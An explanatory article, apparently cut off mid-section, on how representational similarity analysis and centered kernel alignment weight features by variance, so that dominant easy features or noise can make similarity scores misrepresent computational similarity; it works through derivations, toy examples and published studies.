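# How RSA and CKA can misrepresent computational similarity when some features dominate representations

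## What do RSA and CKA measure, and what is computational similarity?

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) and centered kernel alignment (CKA) are statistical methods for comparing the internal activity of two systems, such as two artificial neural networks, two brain regions, or a network and a brain. Both methods use each system's responses to the same set of inputs, and compare the systems by which inputs produce nearly the same activity and which produce very different activity. The result is a single number, and researchers often interpret a high number as a sign that the two systems process information in a similar way. RSA comes from neuroscience, while CKA is more common in machine learning.

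RSA and CKA scores depend most on the input properties that account for most of the variation in activity, which may not be the properties that matter most to what the system does. Two systems can therefore score high while doing partly different things, or low while doing the same thing. To see when this happens, we need to know exactly what the scores measure and what it means for two systems to "do the same thing".

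### The correspondence problem

A layer of a neural network responds to an input with a pattern of activity, one number per unit. A brain region also responds with a pattern, but its numbers come from recorded neurons or from voxels, the small blocks of tissue that functional MRI (fMRI) measures. The pattern is the system's representation of that input.

Two systems usually can't be compared unit by unit because their units don't correspond. If an engineer trains the same network twice from different random starting weights, nothing ties the tenth unit of one copy to the tenth unit of the other. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) notes that hidden neurons have no natural correspondence across networks. The same problem arises in brains. In *Relating population-code representations between man, monkey, and computational models*, Kriegeskorte (2009) considered a precise neuron-to-neuron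 mapping unlikely even between two members of one species. He expected representations at that scale to be as individual as fingerprints, although the regions that hold them serve the same function. Researchers can try to fit a mapping from one system's units to the other's, but Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013) note in *Representational geometry* that this is difficult and generally requires a separate set of experimental data.

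### RSA on four inputs

In *Representational Similarity Analysis*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) proposed comparing two systems by the dissimilarities between their activity patterns instead of comparing the patterns directly. The researcher presents the same set of inputs to both systems and records the pattern that each input produces. Then, within each system, the researcher computes how dissimilar the patterns are for every pair of inputs. These numbers fill a square table, the representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM). Its rows and columns stand for inputs, so a system with two units and a system with two million give tables of the same size, and the researcher can correlate one table with the other.

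A small invented case shows the arithmetic. Take four images: a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square.

- Network A has two units. One gives 2 for blue and 0 for red; the other gives 1 for a square and 0 for a circle.
- Network B has three units. One gives 1 for red, one gives 1 for blue, and one gives 1 for a square; otherwise each gives 0.
- Network C has a single unit, which gives 1 for a square and 0 for a circle.

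For the dissimilarity, use the squared Euclidean distance: subtract one pattern from the other unit by unit, square the differences and add them up. The red circle and the blue square produce (0, 0) and (2, 1) in network A, so their distance is 4 + 1 = 5. Four images make six pairs:

| Pair of images | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| red circle, red square | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| red circle, blue circle | 4 | 2 | 0 |
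| red circle, blue square | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| red square, blue circle | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| red square, blue square | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| blue circle, blue square | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The Pearson correlation between the columns for A and B is 0.96. The two networks arrange the four images in nearly the same way, even though they have different numbers of units and A uses one unit for colour while B uses two. The correlation between A and C is −0.28, because C responds identically to a red circle and a blue circle, whereas A's responses to them are far apart.

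This procedure requires choosing a measure of dissimilarity and a way to compare the finished tables. A popular measure is the correlation distance, 1 minus the correlation between two patterns, which is 0 for perfectly correlated patterns, 1 for uncorrelated ones and 2 for perfectly opposed ones. Kriegeskorte and Kievit note that it disregards the overall level of activation. To compare the tables, many researchers use Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the distances, because they have no reason to expect a linear relation between, say, distances in an fMRI scan and distances in a model. The distances for the six pairs are in the same order in networks A and B, so their Spearman correlation is exactly 1.

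RSA made some comparisons practical that had been very hard to make before. Kriegeskorte reviewed one between humans and monkeys, in the inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects. The human data came from fMRI and the monkey data from recordings of single cells, so there was no sensible way to pair the measurements. The RDMs for the same images nonetheless correlated across the species, and he took this to suggest that the region places objects in a similar space in both. Several computational models that he and his colleagues tried did not account well for the same distances. RSA is interesting because researchers use correlations between RDMs to draw conclusions about how a brain or a model works, but this inference is also where problems arise.

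### Linear CKA

CKA applies the same idea to similarities instead of distances. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) introduced it as an index for comparing neural networks. The index builds on earlier work on kernels, which are functions that give a similarity for any two inputs.

Let $X$ be a matrix with one row for each of $n$ inputs and one column for each unit of one system, with each column's mean subtracted. Let $Y$ be the same for the other system. The Gram matrix $K = XX^\top$ holds the inner product between the first system's centered representations of every pair of inputs, and $L = YY^\top$ holds the same for the second system. Like RDMs, both matrices are $n \times n$ regardless of how many units each system has.

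To compare them, Kornblith and colleagues used the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which Gretton and colleagues had proposed in 2005 as a test of whether two sets of variables are statistically independent:

$$\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L) = \frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(KHLH), \qquad H = I - \tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$$

Multiplying a Gram matrix by $H$ on both sides centers it, so that every row and column sums to zero. The trace is then the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two centered matrices. With inner products as the kernel, HSIC equals the sum of the squared covariances between every unit of one system and every unit of the other, so it is zero when no unit in one system covaries with any unit in the other.

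HSIC grows if someone multiplies all the activity in a system by ten, which is hardly a change in what the system represents. CKA removes this by normalising: it divides the HSIC between the two systems by the geometric mean of each system's HSIC with itself. Write $K_c = HKH$ and $L_c = HLH$ for the centered Gram matrices. The factors of $(n-1)^2$ cancel, which leaves

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(K_c L_c)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(K_c^2)\;\mathrm{tr}(L_c^2)}}$$

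This is the cosine of the angle between the two centered Gram matrices, if one treats each as a long list of numbers. It runs from 0 to 1. For the linear kernel there is an equivalent formula over units, which avoids the Gram matrices altogether:

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The two forms agree because $\mathrm{tr}(XX^\top YY^\top) = \lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2$. The left side compares similarities between inputs, and the right side is a sum over all pairs of units, one from each system. Because the sum includes every pair, the units don't have to be matched across systems. In the four-image example, linear CKA is 0.98 between networks A and B and 0.24 between A and C.

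Kornblith and colleagues also tried a nonlinear kernel, the radial basis function (RBF), in which similarity decreases with distance. It gave results similar to the linear kernel's in most of their experiments, and they used the linear kernel by default. "CKA" below means linear CKA.

### Which changes leave the score alone

CKA is invariant to two kinds of change that matter here, meaning that they leave the score the same. The first is an orthogonal transformation of the space of units, such as a rotation, a reflection or a reordering of the units. If $U$ is such a transformation, then $(XU)(XU)^\top = XUU^\top X^\top = XX^\top$, so the Gram matrix stays the same. The second is multiplying all activity by one positive constant, which the normalisation cancels out. Stretching one direction more than another does change the score.

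Raghu and colleagues argued in 2017 that a good similarity index should be invariant to every invertible linear map, meaning any combination of rotating, stretching and shearing that can be undone. Their reason was that if such a map $A$ transforms the activity in a layer, and the weights $W$ of the next layer change to $A^{-1}W$, the network's output stays exactly the same. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) has this invariance. It finds pairs of directions, one in each representation, along which the activity correlates most strongly, regardless of how much activity lies along them.

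Kornblith and colleagues rejected the idea, and their reasons deserve some attention because the later dispute turns on them.

One reason is a theorem about layers with at least as many units as there are inputs. If two such layers have the same width and each layer's patterns are linearly independent, some invertible linear map turns one layer's patterns into the other's. An index that does not change under such maps must therefore give both layers the same score against any given representation, whatever the layers have learned. This matters in practice because some convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, have layers with more units than the training set has examples.

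A second reason is that stretching a representation affects what the network goes on to learn, even if a later layer could in principle undo the stretch. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, converges first along the directions in which the input varies most, at least in the linear case. Stretching the activity changes this process, while rotating it does not under common ways of setting the starting weights.

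The remaining reason is the empirical finding that networks starting from different random weights develop similar large principal components, the directions along which their activity varies most. Distances between inputs depend mainly on these components, and engineers already use such distances, for example in programs that redraw a photograph in the style of a painting. Kornblith and colleagues considered it a defect that an index with full linear invariance gives the same score to two networks that agree only in their large components and to two that agree only in their small ones.

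CKA's sensitivity to variance was a deliberate choice. "Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" describes linear CKA as resembling CCA with each direction weighted by the variance it explains, and leaves open whether other weightings might suit some settings better. The paper also calls measuring similarity between representations an ill-defined problem, since it is not entirely clear which aspects of a representation an index should focus on.

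### The layer-matching test

Choosing between similarity indexes requires a case where the right answer is known in advance. Kornblith and colleagues proposed training two networks of identical design from different random starting weights, then finding, for each layer of one network, the layer of the other with the highest similarity score. That layer should be the one in the same position.

They trained ten convolutional networks, each ten layers deep, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and counted how often each index picked the right layer:

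| Index | Correct layer found (%) |
|---|---|
| CKA, linear | 99.3 |
| CKA, RBF kernel (three settings) | 80.6 to 99.3 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 |
| HSIC, linear, without normalisation | 22.2 |
| CCA and its variants (five versions) | 1.4 to 15.1 |

The gap is very large, with most CCA versions doing about as well as guessing among ten layers would. Normalisation also matters a good deal, since it is the only difference between HSIC and CKA.

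A companion experiment compared CKA with a measure closer to function, the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on each layer's activity. When the researchers made a network eight times deeper by repeating its layers, CKA showed that more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one, which suggested that they were adding nothing. The classifier results supported this, because accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network.

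*Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) repeated the layer-matching comparison on five networks of a newer design, ResNet-18, and again found that each layer was most similar to its corresponding layer, both for CKA and for a corrected variant. *System identification of neural systems* (2023), which treats CKA as a score of how well a model predicts neural responses, cites the layer-matching result as its reason for choosing CKA over the alternatives.

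This result is narrower than its use suggests. On Transformers, the design behind current language models, Kornblith and colleagues found that every index passed the test, and one version of CCA did slightly better than most. More importantly, all the networks in the test learned the same task from the same data. The test shows that CKA can tell the fourth layer from the seventh. Because it didn't vary what the networks computed, it cannot show that a high score means the same computation or that a low score means a different one. It also didn't settle which index to trust. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity Through Statistical Testing*, observed that the common measures still often disagree on whether networks that differ only in their random starting weights learn similar representations.

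### How RSA and CKA are related

For years the two methods lived in separate literatures. Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, showed that they are nearly the same thing. The squared Euclidean distance between inputs $i$ and $j$ follows from the Gram matrix:

$$D_{ij} = K_{ii} + K_{jj} - 2K_{ij}$$

We can center the RDM as CKA centers the Gram matrix, by multiplying by $H$ on both sides. This removes $K_{ii}$, which is constant along each row, and $K_{jj}$, which is constant along each column, leaving $HDH = -2\,HKH$. The factor −2 appears in both systems and cancels in the cosine. Linear CKA is therefore identical to RSA on squared Euclidean distances if the RDMs are centered and compared by their cosine.

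Ordinary RSA skips the centering, which raises the score. Williams gives a case with three inputs and two units in which CKA is 0 and the cosine between the uncentered RDMs is about 1/3. No arrangement of three points in a plane gives a lower uncentered score. In the four-image example the effect is slight: the cosine between the RDMs of networks A and B is 0.99 without centering and 0.98 with it. Williams leaves whether centering is desirable to further research, and sets aside the versions of RSA that use rank correlation because they are hard to treat mathematically. The equivalence therefore does not cover every version of RSA in the literature, but anything one can prove about how variance enters linear CKA also holds for a standard form of RSA.

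### Features, computations and mechanisms

RSA and CKA scores are supposed to indicate computational similarity. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) defines this precisely enough to test.

A *feature* is an abstract, task-relevant property of an input, defined as the result of applying some function to it, such as the colour of the object in an image or whether a sentence contains the word "cake". (Machine-learning papers, including that of Kornblith and colleagues, also use the word differently, to mean the activity of a single unit.) Some features, such as the value of one input bit, are easy because a linear function of the input can compute them. Others, such as the parity of four bits (whether the number of ones is odd or even), are hard because they require a strongly nonlinear function.

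A *computation* is a system's mapping from inputs to outputs, described in terms of features. A vision network computes shape and colour if it outputs both correctly for images it was not trained on. Correct outputs on training images are not enough, because the network could have memorised those images. Two systems are *computationally similar* to the degree that they compute the same features. Some authors call this functional similarity.

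A feature's *computational role* is what it contributes to the output once the system has computed its value. Lampinen and colleagues imagine a network with two outputs, one for whether a sentence contains "cake" and one for whether it is grammatical. Grammaticality is far harder to compute, but the two features play equivalent roles because each directly determines one output.

The *mechanism* is the series of internal steps a system uses to produce its output. Systems can perform the same computation through different mechanisms. For example, "exclusive or" is true when exactly one of two statements is true. A network can compute it by checking that at least one statement is true and that they are not both true. It can also check for "the first without the second" and for "the second without the first", and report whether either check succeeds. Both methods give the same answer for every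 input, but their intermediate activity differs.

These distinctions follow the three levels of explanation for information-processing systems that the neuroscientist David Marr set out in his book *Vision* (1982). The computational level concerns what the system computes and why. The algorithmic level concerns the representations it uses and the steps that turn input into output. The implementational level concerns the physical parts, such as neurons or transistors, that carry out those steps. Computational similarity, as defined above, concerns only the "what" of the computational level, and mechanism belongs to the algorithmic level. An RDM discards most of the implementation, including which unit did what, but it still describes a representation, which belongs to the algorithmic level. Inferring the computation from an RDM therefore requires a further premise.

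### The assumption that variance indicates importance

Lampinen and colleagues call assumptions about how representation relates to computation "linking assumptions." The one at issue here is that a feature's share of the variance in a representation indicates how important the feature is to what the system computes.

That share has an exact definition. Let $\phi(I)$ be the representation of input $I$, with the mean over all inputs subtracted, and let $f(I)$ be the value of the feature, centered likewise. Fit a linear regression that predicts the activity of every unit from the feature alone, with weights $W$. The variance explained by the feature is

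$$R_f^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert W f(I) - \phi(I)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \phi(I)\rVert^2}$$

In their experiments, Lampinen and colleagues fit the regression on one set of inputs and evaluate it on another. A feature is *dominant* if it explains much more of the variance than other features that contribute equally to the output. Some philosophers would reserve the word "representation" for activity that plays a causal part in behaviour. Lampinen and colleagues leave that condition out of their definition for practical reasons and check it separately in some cases.

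People who use the scores rarely state the assumption outright, but some descriptions of the methods hint at it. Kriegeskorte wrote that an RDM shows which distinctions a representation "emphasizes" and which it "deemphasizes". This is correct as a description of distances, but readers can easily take it as a claim about what matters to the system. Kornblith and colleagues came closer to stating the assumption. They noted that two refinements of CCA had been motivated by the idea that directions with little variance "are less important", and presented CKA as a way to apply the same weighting symmetrically.

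The assumption has some support. Kornblith and colleagues found that the directions shared by two CIFAR-10 networks were mainly those with the most variance. In the layer just before the output, there were about ten shared directions, the same as the number of classes. In that case, the high-variance directions seem to have been the ones relevant to the task. But the networks were trained only to sort photographs into ten classes, and the experiment did not compare an easy feature with a hard one.

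The four images show that a feature's share of the variance can differ from its importance to the computation. In network A, colour explains 80% of the variance and shape explains 20%, only because the colour unit runs from 0 to 2 and the shape unit from 0 to 1. If we add one output for colour and one for shape, the network can get both right every time. Its outputs depend equally on the two features, even though colour explains four times as much variance.

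## Why does one high-variance feature decide the score?

In an idealised case, the formulas for CKA and RSA show exactly how an imbalance like the one in network A affects a similarity score.

### One matrix per feature

Suppose that every feature has the value +1 for half of the inputs and −1 for the other half, and that the features are independent of one another. Write a feature $f$ as a column of $n$ such values, one per input. Then $f^\top f = n$, and $f^\top g = 0$ for any two different features. Suppose also that system A has a separate direction in the space of units for each feature, at right angles to the rest, with variance $a_f$ along it. If $v_f$ is a vector of length 1 in that direction, the representation of input $i$ is

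$$\phi_A(i) = \sum_f \sqrt{a_f}\, f(i)\, v_f$$

Because the directions are at right angles, the inner product between the representations of inputs $i$ and $j$ is the sum of $a_f f(i) f(j)$ over the features. The Gram matrix of system A is therefore

$$K = \sum_f a_f\, f f^\top$$

Each matrix $ff^\top$ has +1 wherever two inputs agree on the feature and −1 wherever they differ. Its rows and columns sum to zero, so centering does not change it. System B's matrix has the same form, $L = \sum_f b_f\, ff^\top$, with its own variances $b_f$. The directions $v_f$ no longer appear, as required for an index that is invariant to rotation.

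CKA needs the trace of $KL$. For two features, $\mathrm{tr}(ff^\top gg^\top) = (f^\top g)^2$, which is $n^2$ if they are the same feature and 0 otherwise. All the cross terms vanish, the factors of $n^2$ cancel, and the result is

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_f a_f b_f}{\sqrt{\sum_f a_f^2\;\sum_f b_f^2}}$$

Under these assumptions, CKA is the cosine of the angle between two lists of variances, with one entry per feature. The formula does not include the output or how hard a feature is to compute. In the four-image example, the variances of colour and shape are (1, 0.25) for network A and (0.5, 0.25) for network B, and the formula gives 0.98, as before.

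### An easy feature and a hard one

In this example, an easy feature has variance 0.50 and a hard one has variance 0.05, similar to the values Lampinen and colleagues measured in trained networks. We leave out the remaining variance for now. Each network below computes its features perfectly, and each feature it computes determines one output.

| First network computes | Second network computes | CKA |
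|---|---|---|
| an easy and a hard feature | the same easy feature, a different hard one | 0.990 |
| an easy and a hard feature | a different easy feature, the same hard one | 0.010 |
| an easy and a hard feature | only that easy feature | 0.995 |
| an easy and a hard feature | only that hard feature | 0.0995 |

The two networks in each of the top two rows share exactly half of their computation, yet one pair scores as nearly identical and the other as unrelated. In the third row, a network that lacks one of the two features still scores 0.995 against a network that has both.

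The two features' variances differ by 10 to 1, but the scores in the top two rows differ by 100 to 1 because the formula multiplies a feature's variance in one network by its variance in the other. The easy feature contributes 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25 when both networks have it, and the hard feature contributes 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. The denominator is 0.2525 in both rows. In the bottom two rows, only one network has the imbalance, so the scores differ by only 10 to 1.

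Much smaller imbalances also have a large effect. If the easy feature has $r$ times the variance of the hard one, two networks that share only the easy feature score $r^2/(1+r^2)$. This score is 0.50 for equal variances, 0.80 for a ratio of 2 and 0.90 for a ratio of 3.

Squaring also makes one large feature outweigh many small ones with the same total variance. Suppose the same easy feature accounts for half of the variance in each of two networks, and the other half is split equally among ten hard features, at 0.05 each, with none of the hard features shared between the networks. The networks have one of their eleven features in common, but their CKA is 0.25/(0.25 + 10 × 0.0025), or 0.91.

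### The same value from RSA

RSA on centered RDMs of squared Euclidean distances gives the same result, by Williams's equivalence. The ordinary Pearson correlation between uncentered RDMs gives the same value if there are many inputs.

Along a feature's direction, two inputs are 0 apart if they agree on the feature and $2\sqrt{a_f}$ apart if they disagree. Their squared distance is therefore four times the summed variance of the features on which they differ. In a network with the easy and the hard feature, the squared distance takes only four values: 0 if the inputs agree on both features, 0.2 if they differ only in the hard one, 2.0 if they differ only in the easy one, and 2.2 if they differ in both.

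With many inputs, about half of all pairs differ in any given feature, and differences in one feature are independent of differences in another. The covariance between the two RDMs is then $4\sum_f a_f b_f$, and the variance of the first RDM is $4\sum_f a_f^2$. Dividing the covariance by the product of the two RDMs' standard deviations gives the CKA formula again, so the numbers in the table hold for Pearson RSA too.

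RSA and CKA give different scores when there are few inputs, because an RDM comparison leaves out each input's distance to itself. With $n$ inputs, this omission creates a correlation of $-1/(n-2)$ between which pairs differ in one feature and which pairs differ in another. The correlation is −0.5 for four images, which is why networks A and C had a Pearson correlation of −0.28 but a CKA of 0.24. For a hundred inputs, it is about −0.01.

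### Correlated features and unequal pattern lengths

Real inputs rarely have independent features. If $f$ and $g$ have correlation $\rho_{fg}$ over the inputs, the cross terms no longer vanish, and the numerator becomes

$$\sum_f\sum_g a_f\, b_g\, \rho_{fg}^2$$

with the sums in the denominator changing in the same way. The square is a general property of the index. Kornblith and colleagues note that linear CKA is equivalent to the RV coefficient, which statisticians introduced in the 1970s to extend the squared correlation from single variables to sets of variables. For two systems with one unit each, CKA is simply the squared correlation between the units.

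If the two different easy features in the earlier example, where the networks share only a hard feature, have a correlation of 0.5, the networks' score rises from 0.010 to 0.26. Almost all of that score comes from the unshared easy features, which contribute 0.0625 to the numerator, while the shared hard feature still contributes 0.0025.

The agreement between CKA and Pearson RSA depends on a different assumption of the idealised case, that all patterns are equally far from the average pattern. Actual patterns often aren't, for instance because a feature is rare or because some images evoke stronger responses across the whole system. With many inputs, the covariance between two RDMs then gains a term that CKA lacks, equal to twice the covariance between the squared lengths of the centered patterns in the two systems. For example, if two systems carry unrelated features but both respond twice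 as strongly to the same half of the images, their CKA is 0 while their Pearson RSA is 0.15.

In *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity*, Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues (2020) give a way to see where this difference comes from. Errors in estimated distances are correlated when the distances share an image, as the distances from image 1 to image 2 and from image 1 to image 3 do. Diedrichsen and colleagues worked out the covariance of these errors and used it to whiten the RDMs. They showed that, with equal and independent noise on every input, the cosine between two whitened RDMs equals linear CKA.

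Whitening divides each pattern of variation in an RDM by the variance of its error. For $n$ inputs, the divisor is $n$ for the average of all distances, $n/2$ for the patterns in which some inputs are far from all the others, and 1 for all other patterns. With a hundred inputs, CKA therefore gives an outlying image one fiftieth of the weight it has in unwhitened RSA. Both methods weight features by variance in the same way, because this weighting appears in the patterns with a divisor of 1.

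### The result in principal components

Nobody needs to know the features to compute a score, and a feature need not line up with any direction that an analysis of the activity would pick out. Kornblith and colleagues give a version of the formula that refers only to principal components. Let $\lambda_i$ be the eigenvalues of the first system's Gram matrix, which are proportional to the variances of its principal components. Let $p_i$ be the matching eigenvectors, which give the position of every input along each component, scaled to length 1. Write $\mu_j$ and $q_j$ for the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the second system. Then

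$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \lambda_i\,\mu_j\,(p_i^\top q_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2\;\sum_j \mu_j^2}}$$

The squared inner product measures how similarly two components order the inputs. It is 1 if the orderings match perfectly or are exact reversals, and 0 if they are unrelated. The score is the sum of these overlaps, each weighted by the product of the two components' variances. In the idealised case, the components are the features themselves, and the expression reduces to the earlier one.

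Setting all the eigenvalues in the numerator to 1 and dividing by the number of components gives a standard version of CCA. It scores 0.5 whether a pair of networks shares only the easy feature or only the hard one, which seems right, but small noise can distort it badly. If the missing 0.45 of the variance in each network is filled with 45 directions of independent noise at 0.01 each, and the networks share both features, CKA is 0.98 but CCA is only 0.04, because just two of its 47 directions match. Weighting by variance protects the score from small random fluctuations, but it also reduces the weight of hard features, because the formula treats low-variance features the same way as low-variance noise.

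Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, tested the weighting on recordings from electrodes in monkeys' brains. They took a dataset, replaced one principal component with random noise of the same variance, and compared the altered dataset with the original. If the replaced component is number $k$, their approximation for the score is

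$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{\sum_{i\neq k}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Destroying a component lowers the score in proportion to the square of that component's variance. In the 0.50/0.05 example, destroying the hard feature lowers the score by about 0.01, and destroying the easy one lowers it by 0.99. The measured scores followed this quadratic curve closely in all five datasets that Cloos and colleagues examined.

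They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from random numbers and adjusting a synthetic dataset step by step to raise its CKA with real recordings. Along the way, they checked what a simple classifier could decode from the synthetic data. One set of recordings came from the frontal eye field of monkeys cued to judge either the colour or the motion of dots. Even when CKA was close to 1, the classifier could not decode the cue from the synthetic data as well as from the recordings. The optimisation had reproduced the largest component early and the smaller ones only at much higher scores.

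Cloos and colleagues then replaced the neural target with random numbers that had the same variance in each component. The synthetic data captured each component at nearly the same score as before. So the order in which the components were captured depended on the distribution of variance, and hardly at all on what they encoded.

The numbers in these synthetic datasets could be adjusted freely, and no network had to produce them by solving the task. The experiment shows that a near-perfect CKA can coexist with missing task information, but not how often this happens between trained networks. It also didn't happen for every recording, and for some the classifier did better on the optimised data than on the original.

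### Noise as the dominant feature

The derivation holds whether or not a feature is relevant to the task, so brightness, slow drift in the recording and noise enter the formula in the same way as colour or shape.

Suppose two networks both compute the easy and the hard feature, but one also has activity of variance 5 along a single direction that doesn't affect its outputs. Their CKA falls from 1 to 0.10. If both networks instead have this irrelevant activity, driven by the same property of the input, but compute entirely different features, their CKA is 0.99. Spreading the same total variance over a hundred directions would lower the first pair's CKA only to 0.71, so diffuse noise has to be very large to dominate the score.

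Recurrent networks, in which activity feeds back into the network at the next time step, tend to settle on the same solution each time they are trained on a given task. To find different solutions, Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, penalised new networks for similarity to an earlier reference network. They decided against using CKA or RSA as the penalty because a network could avoid the penalty by keeping the old solution and adding a lot of irrelevant activity.

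The derivation starts from a reference network whose activity $X$ over $n$ inputs depends on $k$ underlying variables. (For a recurrent network, each time step of each trial counts as an input.) The second network has the same $k$ variables, possibly rotated, plus $d$ additional directions of independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$.

With many more noise directions than inputs, the noise of any two inputs is nearly orthogonal. The noise part of the Gram matrix is then close to $\sigma^2 d$ times the identity matrix, which means that each input resembles only itself. As $\sigma$ grows, this part swamps the rest. The numerator of CKA approaches $\sigma^2 d\,\lVert X\rVert_F^2$ and the denominator approaches $\sigma^2 d\sqrt{n}\,\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F$, so the noise level cancels:

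$$\mathrm{CKA} \to \frac{\lVert X\rVert_F^2}{\sqrt{n}\;\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F} \le \sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}$$

With three variables and 300 inputs, the score cannot exceed 0.10 in this limit, even though a linear map can perfectly recover the reference network's activity from the second network's.

The argument assumes that the two networks have identical underlying variables, that only one has noise, and that this noise is large and independent from one input to the next. Independence is unrealistic, because irrelevant activity in a real recurrent network would change gradually over time. The derivation also needs far more noise directions than inputs, which Qian and Pehlevan's networks don't have. They have 128 units, and a training batch contains 32 trials, each about 100 time steps long in two of the three tasks. Dropping the assumption about noise directions lowers the bound further, to $\sqrt{kd/(n(n+d))}$.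 Qian and Pehlevan derived the loophole mathematically and chose a different penalty, so they did not report a network that had learned to exploit it.

They reach a similar conclusion for RSA, that the score shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, but here their last step doesn't hold. They define RSA as the cosine between uncentered RDMs. Large noise in many directions makes all distances in the second network nearly equal, so its RDM is nearly constant. The cosine between an RDM and a constant one is the RDM's average distance divided by its root-mean-square distance, which does not depend on the number of inputs. This ratio is 0.74 for the network with the easy and the hard feature, so the uncentered score stays well above zero no matter how large the noise is.

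The conclusion is correct for centered RSA, which equals CKA, but needs a qualification for Pearson RSA. Pearson correlation ignores a constant that noise adds to every distance, so the Pearson RSA score falls towards zero only once the random scatter of the noise distances around their average exceeds the spread of the real distances. Noise over a very large number of directions can therefore greatly lower CKA while leaving Pearson RSA almost unchanged.

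In brain data, the constant is rarely the same for every pair. Diedrichsen and colleagues show that measurement noise inflates each squared distance by the variance of the noise in the difference between the two patterns. An image with fewer usable trials appears further from all the others, and two images shown close together in time appear nearer to each other if their noise is correlated. They simulated noise-only recordings of four conditions, with a correlation of 0.15 between neighbouring conditions, and compared the resulting RDMs with two models. One model grouped condition 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, and the other grouped 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. Pearson RSA gave a higher score to the model that grouped neighbouring conditions in about 77% of the simulations.

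The preference disappeared when they estimated distances by cross-validation, which multiplies pattern differences from separate repetitions so that independent noise averages out. But cross-validation can only remove activity that varies from one repetition to the next. If a brain region responds to an image's brightness the same way every time, that response stays in the distances at its full variance, whether or not the region uses brightness for anything.

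## Why do networks represent some features more strongly than others?

The tenfold gap between the easy and the hard feature in the examples above is based on measurements by Lampinen and colleagues. To find out what causes the gap, they changed the features and the training and measured the variance again.

### One bit and the parity of four bits

A network might represent a feature more strongly because more of its output depends on that feature. To rule this out, the researchers gave each feature its own output. They made the features statistically independent, so that the same variance could not count towards two of them. Except in a few cases that they point out, they trained the networks until accuracy on held-out inputs exceeded 95% for every feature, and it often reached 100%.

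The main experiment uses a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a stack of layers in which every unit receives input from all units in the layer below. It has four hidden layers of 256, 128, 64 and 64 units. The network takes a list of random bits as input and gives two yes-or-no answers. The easy feature is the value of one bit, and the hard feature is the parity of four others. The network must learn to ignore the remaining bits.

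The measurements come from the penultimate layer, just before the outputs. By then the network has computed both features, and the remaining step is the same for each: a weighted sum of the activity, compared with a threshold. The measure is the regression-based $R_f^2$ defined earlier, which takes a simple form for a feature with only two values. Let $p$ be the share of inputs with the value 1, and let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ be the average activity patterns for the values 1 and 0. Apart from sampling error,

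$$R_f^2 = \frac{p(1-p)\,\lVert \mu_1 - \mu_0\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\phi(I)\rVert^2}$$

A feature explains a lot of variance if changing its value moves the average activity a long way.

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up paper on what this means for neuroscience, puts the easy feature's share at over 50% and the hard feature's at around 5%. The imbalance also appears in single units. Most units respond to the easy feature, which tends to explain more of the activity even in units that carry information about the hard one.

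The main experiments favour the easy feature by repeating its bit on four input units, to match the four inputs of the hard feature. When the bit appeared only once, the gap was slightly smaller, but the pattern was the same. Deeper networks and networks with smaller starting weights had larger gaps, while layer width made little difference.

### What the network learns first

The easy feature has an advantage before training starts. A linear classifier can already decode it from the penultimate layer with at least 98% accuracy, because layers with random weights pass on much of their input. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) found a similar pattern in image networks. In untrained networks of two designs, colour was the easiest feature to decode, followed by shape and then texture. When they trained networks on images in which two of these features predicted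 the label equally well, the networks always came to represent the feature that had been easier to decode before training much more strongly than the other.

The MLP reaches its maximum accuracy on the easy feature almost at once, but the variance explained by that feature keeps growing long afterwards. It grows most while accuracy on the hard feature is improving fastest. The units that end up carrying the most information about the hard feature also carried the most about the easy one early on, and learning the hard feature amplifies both signals. In networks trained on four features at a time, adding hard features increased the variance explained by the simpler ones, while adding easy features reduced the variance explained by the rest.

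To separate learning order from difficulty, Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks on one feature until they had fully learned it, then added the other. Starting with the easy feature changed little, since networks learn it first anyway. When networks started with the hard feature, it explained more variance at first, but the easy feature overtook it soon after being added. Starting with the hard feature narrowed the gap in variance explained but did not close it, so learning order is only part of the explanation.

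### Several ways to compute the same feature

A hard feature can also be computed in several ways. The natural encodings of a single bit are all linear transformations of one another. But the two methods section 1 gave for computing "exclusive or" discard different information along the way, so no transformation, linear or not, turns the intermediate activity of one exactly into that of the other.

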